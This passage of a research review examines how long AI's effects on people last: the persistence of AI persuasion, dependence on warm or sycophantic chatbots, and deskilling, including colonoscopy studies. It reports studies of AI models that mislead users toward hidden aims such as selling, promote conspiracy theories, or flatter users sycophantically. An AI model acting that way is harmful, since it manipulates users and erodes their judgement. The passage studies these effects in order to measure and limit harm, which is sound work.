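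The first conversation could have lasting consequences even if it did not affect the new decision, because the charity kept the money from the first round. Likewise, if an AI system persuades someone the day before an election, whether that person still agrees months later hardly affects the result. Long follow-ups are most informative about beliefs that people keep acting on.

The paper first appeared in June 2026, three months before the follow-up. It showed that AI had beaten expert humans, but nobody could yet know that most of the AI's effect would disappear. More research labour would not have helped, because the earliest conversations were then only about eight months old and the latest had taken place in May. The team did not preregister the follow-up, which normally leaves more room to choose a flattering analysis, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for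 the main experiments, which reduces that risk.

### Could the one-month result have predicted the ten-month result?

Suppose that in June someone had tried to forecast the ten-month result from the 2025 finding that 36% to 42% of an effect survives one month. The middle of that range is 39%. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the same proportion disappears every month. The share left after *t* months is then

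*R*(*t*) = 0.39^*t*

After ten months, the formula leaves 0.39^10, or about 0.008%, of the original effect. The AI systems' 12.9 points would have shrunk to a thousandth of a point, but 1.9 points remained. Some of the conversations were only five months old at the follow-up, but even after five months the formula leaves 0.9%, or 0.1 points, which is below the bottom of the confidence interval.

A curve that falls quickly and then flattens, like the one Ebbinghaus found for forgetting, would do better. One such curve is a power law:

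*R*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(−*b*)

Here *b* is chosen so that the curve passes through 39% at one month. The forecast also depends on whether *t* counts months or days, because that affects how soon the decline begins to slow.

| Curve through 39% at one month | Left after two months | Left after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15% | 0.008% |
| Power law, *t* in months | 22% | 4% |
| Power law, *t* in days | 32% | 21% |
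| Observed | About 100% (conspiracy beliefs) | 14% (policy opinions) |

All three curves fit the one-month figure perfectly, but their ten-month forecasts range from almost nothing to a fifth of the effect. The actual result fell between the forecasts of the two power laws. A fourth possibility is that most of the effect fades within a few months and the remaining 14% is permanent. Only a later follow-up could distinguish a permanent remainder from a slow decline.

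A two-week follow-up would have been even less informative. If an effect decays exponentially at this rate, nearly two-thirds of it remains after 14 days, which is consistent with Mahjabin and Baten's data. A study of that length and size cannot distinguish a lasting change from one that will disappear within a year.

This calculation illustrates the difficulty of forecasting but does not measure it, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. The participants were different, the AI models were mostly different, and the conversations in the later experiments were longer. The one-month share in the 2026 experiments may have been well above 39%. If it was 82%, for example, exponential decay would give 14% at ten months, and the forecast would have been accurate. The actual share is unknown because the 2026 team did not contact participants at one month.

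Conspiracy beliefs do not fit any of the curves in the table. The changes in these beliefs may have lasted partly because the conversations dealt with each person's own evidence. They may also have lasted because people rarely hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory, whereas government policies are often in the news. Both explanations are plausible after the fact, but a researcher could not have used either to predict how long the changes would last.

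Psychological theory was not a reliable guide either. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders, though they note that there was some reason to expect it. Attitudes that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the AI systems sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people little opportunity to think of objections.

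Anyone who predicted in June that most of the effect would fade would have been right. Even the exponential forecast was off by only about two points on a 100-point scale, which is close enough for many decisions. But the same forecast applied to conspiracy beliefs would have been off by about 14 points after only two months.

### One conversation or months of use

These follow-ups mostly measure how much effect remains from a single conversation about a topic. Someone who consults an AI system every day may have the next conversation before the effect of the last one has faded, so the effects could build up.

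How far the effects of repeated conversations build up depends on how each effect fades. Suppose a person had one persuasive conversation a month, each adding 12.9 points. If 39% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total just after a conversation would level off at 12.9/(1 − 0.39), or about 21 points. If 14% of each conversation's effect were permanent, the total would keep rising by about 1.8 points a month until it reached the end of the scale. Both cases are unrealistic, because a tenth conversation about the same policy would probably repeat old arguments and persuade less than the first. Months of use might also change how much the person trusts the system or feels attached to it, which would alter the effect of later conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

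The closest thing so far is the dataset in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four ten-turn conversations with an AI model, one a week. Each person kept the same model and discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

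Researchers can use these data to see whether people report smaller changes in the fourth week than in the first, and whether some models or personality types are associated with larger changes. Participants also rated their trust in language models before each conversation, so researchers can see whether trust changed from week to week.

The data cannot show how long a change of opinion lasts. Participants rated their opinions only after each conversation, so a rating in week four mixes whatever remained from the first three weeks with the effect of the latest conversation. The study took no further measurements after the fourth session. It also had no group without AI conversations, so a drift over the four weeks could have come from the news or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Asking people how much a conversation changed their minds is also a weaker test than having them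 state their positions before and after it.

A study that could settle how long these changes last would need a randomly chosen control group, measurements of belief before and after each session, and a follow-up after the last session. With six months of use and a ten-month follow-up, the study would take at least 16 months.

### People who drop out and events in between

Long studies tend to lose participants. About 14% of Mahjabin and Baten's participants did not complete all three measurements, and Costello and colleagues lost the same share in their first experiment. In the 2026 policy experiments, 31% of participants did not return. *Talk2AI* began with 2,644 registered users, and only 29% of them completed everything and passed the quality checks. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the follow-up results can be wrong however large the sample is.

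Researchers can calculate how much dropout might have distorted an estimate. Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. The same kind of calculation for the policy experiments gives a much wider range. Assuming the missing 31% had originally shifted as much as everyone else, the average effect at follow-up would be about 1.3 points if they had kept none of that shift, instead of 1.9. If they had kept all of it, the average would be about 5.4, and the retained share would be 41% instead of 14%. Both extremes are unlikely. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, and that AI's lead remained after adjusting for missing participants. AI systems could probably reduce dropout by sending reminders and finding convenient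 times for people, so extra labour would improve this part of a long study.

Outside events are harder to deal with, because months of news, conversations and elections can change anyone's opinion. A randomised control group goes through the same months, so comparing the groups removes any change that affects both equally. But events can also erase the difference between them. Suppose an AI system raises support for a policy from 50 to 63 while the control group stays at 50. The government then adopts the policy, it works well, and ten months later support is 63 in both groups. The measured effect has fallen to zero even though nobody who was persuaded has changed back. The retained share depends partly on what happened during those ten months, so the same experiment in another year might give a different figure.

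How long a false belief lasts depends on whether anyone corrects it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase.

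The two-month result on conspiracy theories concerns an AI model that talked people out of beliefs, whereas the safety concern is mainly about models that mislead people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people who asked an AI model for everyday advice. In some cases the model had a hidden aim, such as selling them something. The researchers measured participants' beliefs just before and after the conversation, then told them about the hidden aims. Telling participants promptly protects them, but it also makes it impossible to see how long the effect would have lasted otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to leave people misled for months, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow that.

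## How long does dependence on AI take to show?

Dependence on AI develops through repeated use, whereas a single conversation can change a belief. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who enjoys a chatbot more each week will probably want to use it more. But a person who has become dependent wants to use the chatbot as much as before, or more, while enjoying it less.

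A first session cannot reveal dependence, because a new user may be keen only because they are enjoying the chatbot. Researchers can only find out whether the keenness outlasts the enjoyment by measuring both again later.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In a four-week trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers used a version of Llama, which anyone can download and modify, and set it to one of five levels of "relationship-seeking". At the top level it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences, while at the bottom level it was cold and formal. Half of the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal and emotional topics, and the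 rest debated UK policy. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The team controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in the direction associated with a trait. Adding the full vector gave the warmest version and subtracting it gave the coldest. The unmodified model and the versions with the vector at half strength fell in between.

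In the first session, participants rated the two warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the two colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the lead would have disappeared in the seventh week. The trial ended in the fourth, so it is unclear whether people would eventually have preferred the colder versions.

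Wanting, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher on average for the warmer versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all five levels of warmth, and faster for the warmer versions. Over the same period, participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

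The rise in separation distress is hard to interpret because most of it came in the last week. After each of the first three weeks, the conversations resumed on Monday, but after the fourth they were over for good, so the same question referred to a bigger loss. Attachment may have been growing all along and become visible only when access was about to end. Or people may dislike endings, in which case a two-week trial might have produced the same jump. Researchers could separate these explanations by ending access at different times for different random groups, as in the stepped double wedge design that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

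One other result suggests that attachment did grow with use. At the end of both studies, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. Both groups were told about the shutdown, so a dislike of endings does not explain the difference. But participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

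After four weeks, the extra wanting had come with no measurable benefit to emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations between participants with warmer and colder versions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly during a conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month.

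### What a one-day study would have missed

In the first session, people found warmer models more engaging and more likeable, and there was no sign of harm, so researchers who stopped there would have concluded that warmer models were better. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on preferences collected in single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

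Contacting the same people again a month later would not have corrected the mistake. The single-session group had that follow-up, and the effects that appeared after four weeks of use were not detectable:

| Effect of warmer versions compared with colder ones | After one session | After four weeks of use |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how engaging the AI was | +11 points | +4 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | None detected a month later | +5.8 points |
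| Belief that AI systems are conscious | None detected a month later | +4.9 points |
| Emotional and social health | None detected a month later | None detected |

A month passed for both groups, but only one used the AI during that time. To study dependence, researchers therefore most need to lengthen the exposure period. The belief studies needed only a few minutes of exposure, followed by a wait.

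Longer exposure would also make it easier to identify which people are becoming dependent. Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that suggests dependence. The warmer versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were about emotional topics.

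Each person's trend in wanting rested on at most four weekly ratings, so many individuals were probably misclassified. If a straight line is fitted to one person's ratings, the standard error of its slope is

SE = *σ* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

*σ* is the random variation in a single rating, *t* is the time of each rating in weeks, and *t̄* is the average of those times. For four weekly ratings, the sum is 5. Taking 20 ratings over the same period would raise the sum to about 17 and make the slope 1.8 times as precise. Twelve weekly ratings would raise it to 143 and make the slope 5.3 times as precise, with fewer ratings in total. AI interviewers could easily collect the 20 ratings, but the twelve-week series gains most of its precision from its longer duration. The calculation assumes a steady trend and independent errors, and real ratings would probably depart from both.

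### Other trials of three to five weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

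The randomised comparisons showed small differences. With time spent on ChatGPT held constant, people assigned to the neutral and expressive voices were less emotionally dependent at the end than those assigned to text (coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). Personal topics also led to slightly less dependence than freely chosen ones, but slightly more loneliness. Holding time constant complicates these results because the assigned voice affected how long people used ChatGPT, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. If the expressive voice encourages longer use and longer use encourages dependence, the adjustment leaves part of the voice's harm out of the estimate.

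In the trial's better-known result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same trial, found the clearest increases in dependence among the heaviest users. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, even if the chatbot did no harm.

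The trial also had no group without AI. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The team first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so the baseline includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a group without AI. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. The chatbot group had a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the groups did not differ significantly on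 day 21. Results from a two-week trial would therefore have been more worrying than those from the full three weeks, though with so many comparisons the earlier differences may have been due to chance.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports a follow-up four weeks after the trial, in which the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually addictive for everyone. It also illustrates why continued use alone is a poor measure of dependence, since few people would worry about someone who kept doing a daily crossword because they enjoyed it.

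With about 78 people in each group at the end, the Replika trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A larger trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), found an effect less than half that size. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic (readily affirming whatever the user thought), neutral or challenging, or had no assigned AI. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), but did not spend less time with other people.

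Some effects in this trial appeared early. Near the start, the sycophantic group became more inclined to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family, and this shift lasted all three weeks. In another experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. Early measurements can therefore give some warning, but an expectation after one conversation is not the same as lower satisfaction after three weeks.

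Participants' feeling of being understood moved in opposite directions in the two trials. It rose over three weeks in the sycophancy trial, most steeply for the sycophantic version, but fell over four weeks in the steering trial, most steeply for the warmer versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could explain the difference. Extending the two trends to six months would give opposite predictions. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

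Guingrich and Graziano list earlier studies that assigned people to use a chatbot for three to five weeks, so the longest randomised exposure in research on chatbot attachment and dependence appears to be about five weeks. Volunteers in a study by Lally and colleagues typically took 66 days to form a habit, which is nearly twice as long.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Those in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about two and a half hours over the month, and the 21-day Replika trial required three and a half hours. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour a day would pass both totals within four days. The lack of an average harm in these trials is weak evidence about how such a person would fare.

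The longer studies are observational. Phang and colleagues used automated analysis of conversations to follow around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but increased in a small group, and the team could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives were responsible. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The main difficulty is determining the direction of cause. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to companions out of loneliness, which continued use could then deepen. Following people for longer shows which change came first, but it does not rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both.

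### Do the questionnaires detect dependence?

Dependence may seem slow to appear partly because the questionnaires miss it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI still scored, as a group, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey, including the two that the OpenAI and MIT trial relied on. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots, both these 74 and the other respondents typically gave the lowest possible answer.

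The young people mostly described dependence as consulting a chatbot before making any decision, being unable to start a project without one, and feeling that their own abilities were declining, rather than as emotional attachment. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so a question about sadness when conversations end would probably miss most of the group. There is a hint of the same pattern in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where practical topics were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones among heavier users.

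People's own descriptions are not a perfect standard either. Someone who uses a chatbot constantly because it is very useful may call that dependence, even though their desire to use it is in proportion to the benefit. People who considered themselves more dependent did tend to agree more with several of the items, so the scales had some value, but a low score does not show that someone is free of dependence. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average emotional dependence score after one week was 1.45 out of 5, which may reflect the scale as much as the participants' actual dependence.

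A more sensitive questionnaire could detect dependence sooner. If a questionnaire detects only severe distress, researchers have to continue the study until some participants are severely distressed, whereas a more sensitive one might detect a change in the second week. AI could help by drafting questions and analysing thousands of interviews, although researchers would still need a long study to validate the new questionnaire.

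Milton and colleagues found two simpler signs of dependence. People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. They were also more likely to say their use had increased a lot. Session length did not distinguish the groups. Researchers who want to measure an increase in use, rather than rely on people's memory of it, have to wait for it to happen.

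### How long may researchers expose people to a suspected harm?

A trial of dependence on AI has to run long enough for dependence to develop, but researchers should stop giving participants the AI once they have good reason to think it is hurting them. If they would have to stop before dependence has had time to develop, no randomised trial can answer the question, however much research labour is available.

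About 800 participants in the steering trial had one of the warmer versions. At one extra case for every 23 people, the trial would have caused about 35 extra cases of the dependence pattern. The pattern is only an early sign, and four weeks of short conversations probably did most of these people no lasting harm. A year-long trial to find out whether the sign leads to serious dependence would be harder to justify, because if it does, the trial could cause serious dependence in some participants.

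To protect participants, Kirk and colleagues included a button in every conversation for reporting harm and ending the session. Participants used it only for technical problems. The team also gave weekly debriefings and, at the end, explained the study's purpose and offered advice on relationships with AI. Similar safeguards in a longer trial would include a rule for stopping if participants got worse. That rule would protect people, but it would also end the trial just as the harm became clear, before anyone learned how severe it would become or whether it would pass.

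The need for consent also limits research on commercial products. Phang and colleagues argue that a company's users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This would rule out secretly giving a million people a warmer chatbot for a year. People who agree may differ from those most at risk, and an ethics committee might exclude anyone already in distress.

The maximum may be less strict than it appears. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more relationship-seeking than their unmodified Llama, and its warmth was about halfway to the level that produced the most attachment. A committee could reasonably allow a long trial of a product that participants would use anyway, because taking part would add little risk. Researchers could also assign some heavy users to a colder version, or to less use, and leave the others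 as they were, so that nobody would be exposed to more of the suspected harm than before. Such a trial would show whether reducing use helps people who may already be dependent, but not how long they took to become dependent.

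## How long does it take to detect skill loss from using AI?

An experiment can show within an hour that people do worse after losing access to an AI system, but showing that they have lost a skill they used to have takes months or years. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases people do badly on a test without AI.

People may do badly without AI for different reasons. Someone who has just lost access may do worse for a while because they are less motivated or still expect help. A student who lets AI do the exercises may never learn the skill, which *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) calls "never-skilling", a term from earlier work. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had, as may happen when an experienced doctor works with AI. To detect it, researchers need people who already have the skill, a measurement from before they used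 AI, and enough time for the skill to decline.

Studies often use "deskilling" to mean more than the loss of an existing skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. They treat the test score as a measure of deskilling, but someone could score low because they learned little from the practice, without losing any ability they already had.

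### What an hour or a week can show

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports experiments on what happens just after people lose access to AI. The 1,222 participants solved short arithmetic and reading problems, some with an AI assistant. After losing the assistant about ten minutes in, its users solved fewer problems and gave up more often than participants who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to do arithmetic, and Riva and colleagues note that the drop may partly reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions.

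A single session can also show that AI has interfered with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Riva and colleagues, those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is about the smallest that an experiment with 52 people can reliably detect. The experiment could not show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library, or whether AI had affected the programming skills they already had.

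*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment that shows why never-skilling can look like deskilling. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order by following a set of rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without simulated AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point. The deduction was small for one group and larger for another, and a third group had no help.

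Between the first and final phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The low-price group improved on average, but less than the others, and a researcher who looked only at the final scores might have mistaken this smaller gain for skill loss. The difference in improvement is itself uncertain, because it passed only a lenient statistical test. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but Wu and colleagues did not assign anyone to do so.

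In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI improved students' test scores a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later it was still 3.9 points ahead. The later lead was 54% of the original in percentage points, but 75% in standard deviations (0.21 out of 0.28), because the later scores were less spread out.

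The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This is plausible, but the students chose how to use AI, and weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to have it write for them. That group was also very small. About 70% of students with access used AI, and Contractor and Reyes classed 9% of these users as having it do the work, which is about seven people if half of the 211 students had access.

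A week was long enough to show that the students retained some of what they learned. But the study could not detect deskilling, because most of them knew little about their topic beforehand.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to help spot these growths. The system was on only on some days, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

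The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

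Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill they are still practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may be less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. If so, their performance may have fallen more from reduced attention than from lost ability, and it might recover quickly once they knew they would not get the AI back.

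The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The later patients were younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, although more of them were men, which raises it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could explain the result, because the study had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months.

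Detection rates may also have fallen because the doctors were busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busy doctors may spend less time inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the camera, but the study had no data on this withdrawal time. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if some of those high rates were due to luck.

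Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors. The men's fall could easily be chance. Although the women did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies, they accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. With so few doctors, a change in the work of two or three of them could have strongly affected the result.

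*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another criticism, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in the study's secondary outcomes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a relative fall of 20%, close to the 21% fall in the main measure, but it missed statistical significance because the estimate was less precise. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, but these were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

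In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025, when they and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied to letters in the journal, describing the study as a source of hypotheses and calling for trials to test whether the effect was genuine. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors with a reliable tool may sensibly shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

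The Polish data show why researchers need measurements from before AI arrived. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% of those without, so a trial that began then would have measured a gain of about 3 percentage points from AI. But both rates were below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had AI. Either AI had eroded doctors' skill and made up for only part of the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

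### What longer studies found

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection (2025)* reports a study that followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023, twelve times as long as the Polish doctors' exposure to AI. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced maintained a high detection rate, and the others showed no significant change.

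However, the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, and the centre had no group who never used AI. In their February 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that this makes the effects of AI hard to isolate. Over three years, doctors might have improved with experience while losing some skill from using AI, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication in which AI was withdrawn. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

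For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the periods before and after AI use in the less experienced group. They found no evidence of deskilling in either group.

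The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss less likely but does not exclude a moderate one. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change after AI has a lower limit at an odds ratio of 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after AI is removed. This would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive. But it does not explain why detection did not fall at the centre in the three-year study, where doctors also alternated between working with and without AI.

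Both 2025 studies and the Norwegian trial concern software that marks growths on a screen. There is less evidence about other kinds of professional judgement. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026), the year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cite, describes an erosion of expertise based on workplace case studies. Observing people closely for a year can show how their work changes and which losses they notice. However, without a comparable group working without AI, it cannot establish how much of a decline AI caused, and experts may misjudge their own skill.

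A shorter study of university students and staff was also inconclusive. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people three times over six months, with between 21 and 36 participants each time. They had no control group, and some participants left or joined between surveys. They consider six months too short to show how skills develop in the long term.

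### How long would a decisive trial take?

A decisive trial would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI, measure their unaided detection before and during AI use, and follow them up after AI was removed. Regular days without AI would let the researchers measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. The researchers would also record colonoscope withdrawal times and the reason for each colonoscopy.

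The number of colonoscopies depends on the size of the fall the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

By this calculation, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group. Some doctors are consistently better than others, so colonoscopies by the same doctor are not independent, and the trial might need twice as many. The Polish doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies without AI in three months. At that rate, the doubled requirement would take about 48 doctors in each group, or about five times as many in total as in the Polish study. Detecting a fall of 3 points instead of 6 would take roughly four times as many doctors again.

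A trial with about 100 doctors would take 21 months: three months of measurement before they start using AI, a year of use, and six months after it is withdrawn. Measuring the doctors without AI during the year of use would add no time. With 300 doctors, the measurement before AI could take one month instead of three, which would shorten the trial to 19 months. Even with unlimited doctors, the trial would take at least 18 months.

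A year of use is a guess, because nobody knows how quickly a skill like this declines. If the Polish result is correct, the trial would detect the decline after three months of use, or six months from the start, and researchers could report it then. Ruling out harm would take longer, because the trial would have to run for as long as the harm might take to appear. A year without a decline, for example, would not rule out one after five years.

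Budzyń and colleagues suggest a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor spends one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This would need fewer doctors, since each would act as their own comparison. But it would take longer, because any skill lost during the AI period could carry over into the next one, so researchers would have to leave a gap for it to recover. They do not yet know how long the gap should be.

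Most of the delay in getting the Polish evidence came after the colonoscopies were finished. They took place over six months, ending in March 2022, but the article did not appear until August 2025. Two of the researchers spent April to October 2022 collecting data from written reports of the procedures. AI systems could now do most of that work in about a day. In Norway, by contrast, the colonoscopies took more than three and a half years, from November 2021 to June 2025, and the article appeared a year later.

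### Skills that grow, and an older case

A long trial also needs to allow for the possibility that AI makes people better at working without it. Riva and colleagues describe customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gain when their AI assistant was temporarily unavailable. They also describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, the lasting advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers and the juniors showed no average gain, so the improvement in drafts was a misleading measure of who had learned more.

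In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path that an expert's instruments would take. They kept their lead over a control group in three sessions without guidance, and did better on six key measures at the final assessment. Like the short experiments, this study tested learning, but it had the opposite result. It is not evidence of how years of guidance would affect an experienced surgeon's skill.

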